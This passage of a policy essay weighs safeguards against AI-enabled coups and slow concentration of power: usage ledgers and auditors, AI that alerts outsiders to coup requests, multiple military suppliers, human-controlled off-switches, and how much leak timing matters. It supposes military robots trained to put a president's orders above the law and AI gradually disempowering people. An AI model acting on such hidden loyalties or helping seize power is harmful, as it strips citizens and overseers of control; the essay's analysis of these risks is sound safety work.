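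Companies would also disclose who uses their AI, for what purpose and with how much compute. Trusted outsiders, including legislators from every major party, would get the sensitive details, and the public would get a redacted version. Reading such a ledger is close to a threshold task, because its length depends on how many users and projects it lists, not on how much compute they use. An auditor could ask why a chief executive's private project was using a tenth of the company's chips. The ledger would be useless if the company could leave that project out, so Forethought wants independent auditors with enough access to verify it.

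Another proposal is for companies to configure their AI to alert independent parties if somebody asks it to help with a coup, which would partly make up for the loss of human witnesses. An AI workforce might then contain more potential informants than the human one it replaced, unless the aggressor could retrain it first.

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, which should themselves use AI from different companies, so that no single supplier could subvert the whole force. If Davidson is right about the 10%, this protects less than it seems to. With three equal suppliers, one corrupt supplier would control a third of the machines, which could be enough to seize power if the other two thirds did nothing. The other machines, or the human forces, would have to be ready to resist. Forethought also proposes an off-switch that people control, which doesn't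 rely on the AI's own judgement and takes almost no compute to use.

An aggressor in power could try to remove all these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing some of them would require another party's consent, as with the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government. Removing others would harm powerful people, who might fight back. Some leaders may plan a coup only if an easy opportunity comes up, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some attempts.

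Few of these measures are enforceable in the United States. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. An auditor who discovered a plot might therefore have to report it to a board that the plotter chairs.

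### A year before, a week before and a day after

Suppose leaked files prove that a president had the army's new robots trained to put the president's orders above the law. The cases below differ only in when the files leak.

If the leak arrives a year before the robots enter service, legislators can still refuse to pay for them, the army can choose another supplier, and engineers can retrain the systems. Courts may also have time to act. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in 17 days, though the SyRI case took two years. More compute would add little. Eight rented chips could process a leak as large as the Panama Papers in three and a half days, and cutting that to eight hours would hardly matter with a year to act.

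With only a week left, those three days matter a great deal, and renting 80 chips instead of eight could be the best use of a newsroom's money. People would still have to check the files the AI picked out, which would take one reporter about nine weeks but 20 reporters only a little over two days. Legislation and most lawsuits would be too slow, so stopping the president would fall to commanders, engineers with access to the robots and anyone who controlled an off-switch. They would have to trust the report almost immediately.

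The aggressor could also get more done in that week than the checkers. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, so the aggressor could do seven months' to seven years' worth of planning in a week. A checker with similar AI could plan just as fast, but the legislators would still need to travel to the capital and vote.

If the evidence arrives a day after the president takes control of the robots, reading it faster achieves almost nothing. Extra compute could help restrain the president only if the checker used it to disable the robots or break into their control systems. The checker would then be competing against some of the best AI in the country, and even equal compute might not be enough, because the president could send robots to the checker's data centre. The evidence could still persuade foreign governments, or human soldiers if the army had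 enough of them left, and prosecutors might use it years later.

More compute therefore helps most when time is short but someone can still act. A checker would usually do better to spend money on investigating earlier, such as by auditing military AI before the army buys it, than on a reserve of chips for the final week.

How much warning checkers can expect depends on how fast AI improves. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson estimated around a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within five years. 80,000 Hours worries that elections would be too infrequent to have much influence if progress were that fast.

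### Slow erosion

A coup has a moment when people can see that something is wrong. Hadshar told Qureshi that power could become extremely concentrated without such a moment. In Hadshar's example, the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems help the parties choose candidates who suit the big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the most generous handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

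Checks that need little compute have more time to work against this kind of erosion. Davidson's example of a slow takeover is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the middle of the 20th century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Over decades, reporters can compare records and courts can rule on one step at a time. Much of the evidence may be public. Suppose a government automates 5% of its remaining civil service jobs each year. No single year looks alarming, but after 20 years only 36% of the jobs are left (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A citizen could see this decline in published staffing figures without using any AI.

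The difficulty is getting people to act. Hadshar gives several reasons why they might not, even though almost everyone stands to lose. They may not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power, or they may be preoccupied with a war or unemployment. Enormous profits from AI could also buy off some of the most influential people. A leaked order to surround parliament avoids much of the confusion, because nearly everyone understands what it means.

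On balance, checks that need little compute still work better against slow erosion than against a sudden coup, provided that identifiable people are driving the erosion and still need some of the institutions they are weakening. Courts and voters then get more than one chance to respond, so a mistake need not be final. Against a coup, such checks work only while the plotters are still preparing it.

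Sometimes nobody may be driving the erosion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated attempt to seize power, because AI outcompetes them at almost everything. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to use either to protect workers. The result might not be a power grab, because, as *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out, many actors could still share power, though none of them would be human. Published statistics might be enough to expose such a change, but a checker would have no plotter to sue or remove from office, and any company or ministry that held back on its own could lose out to those that didn't.
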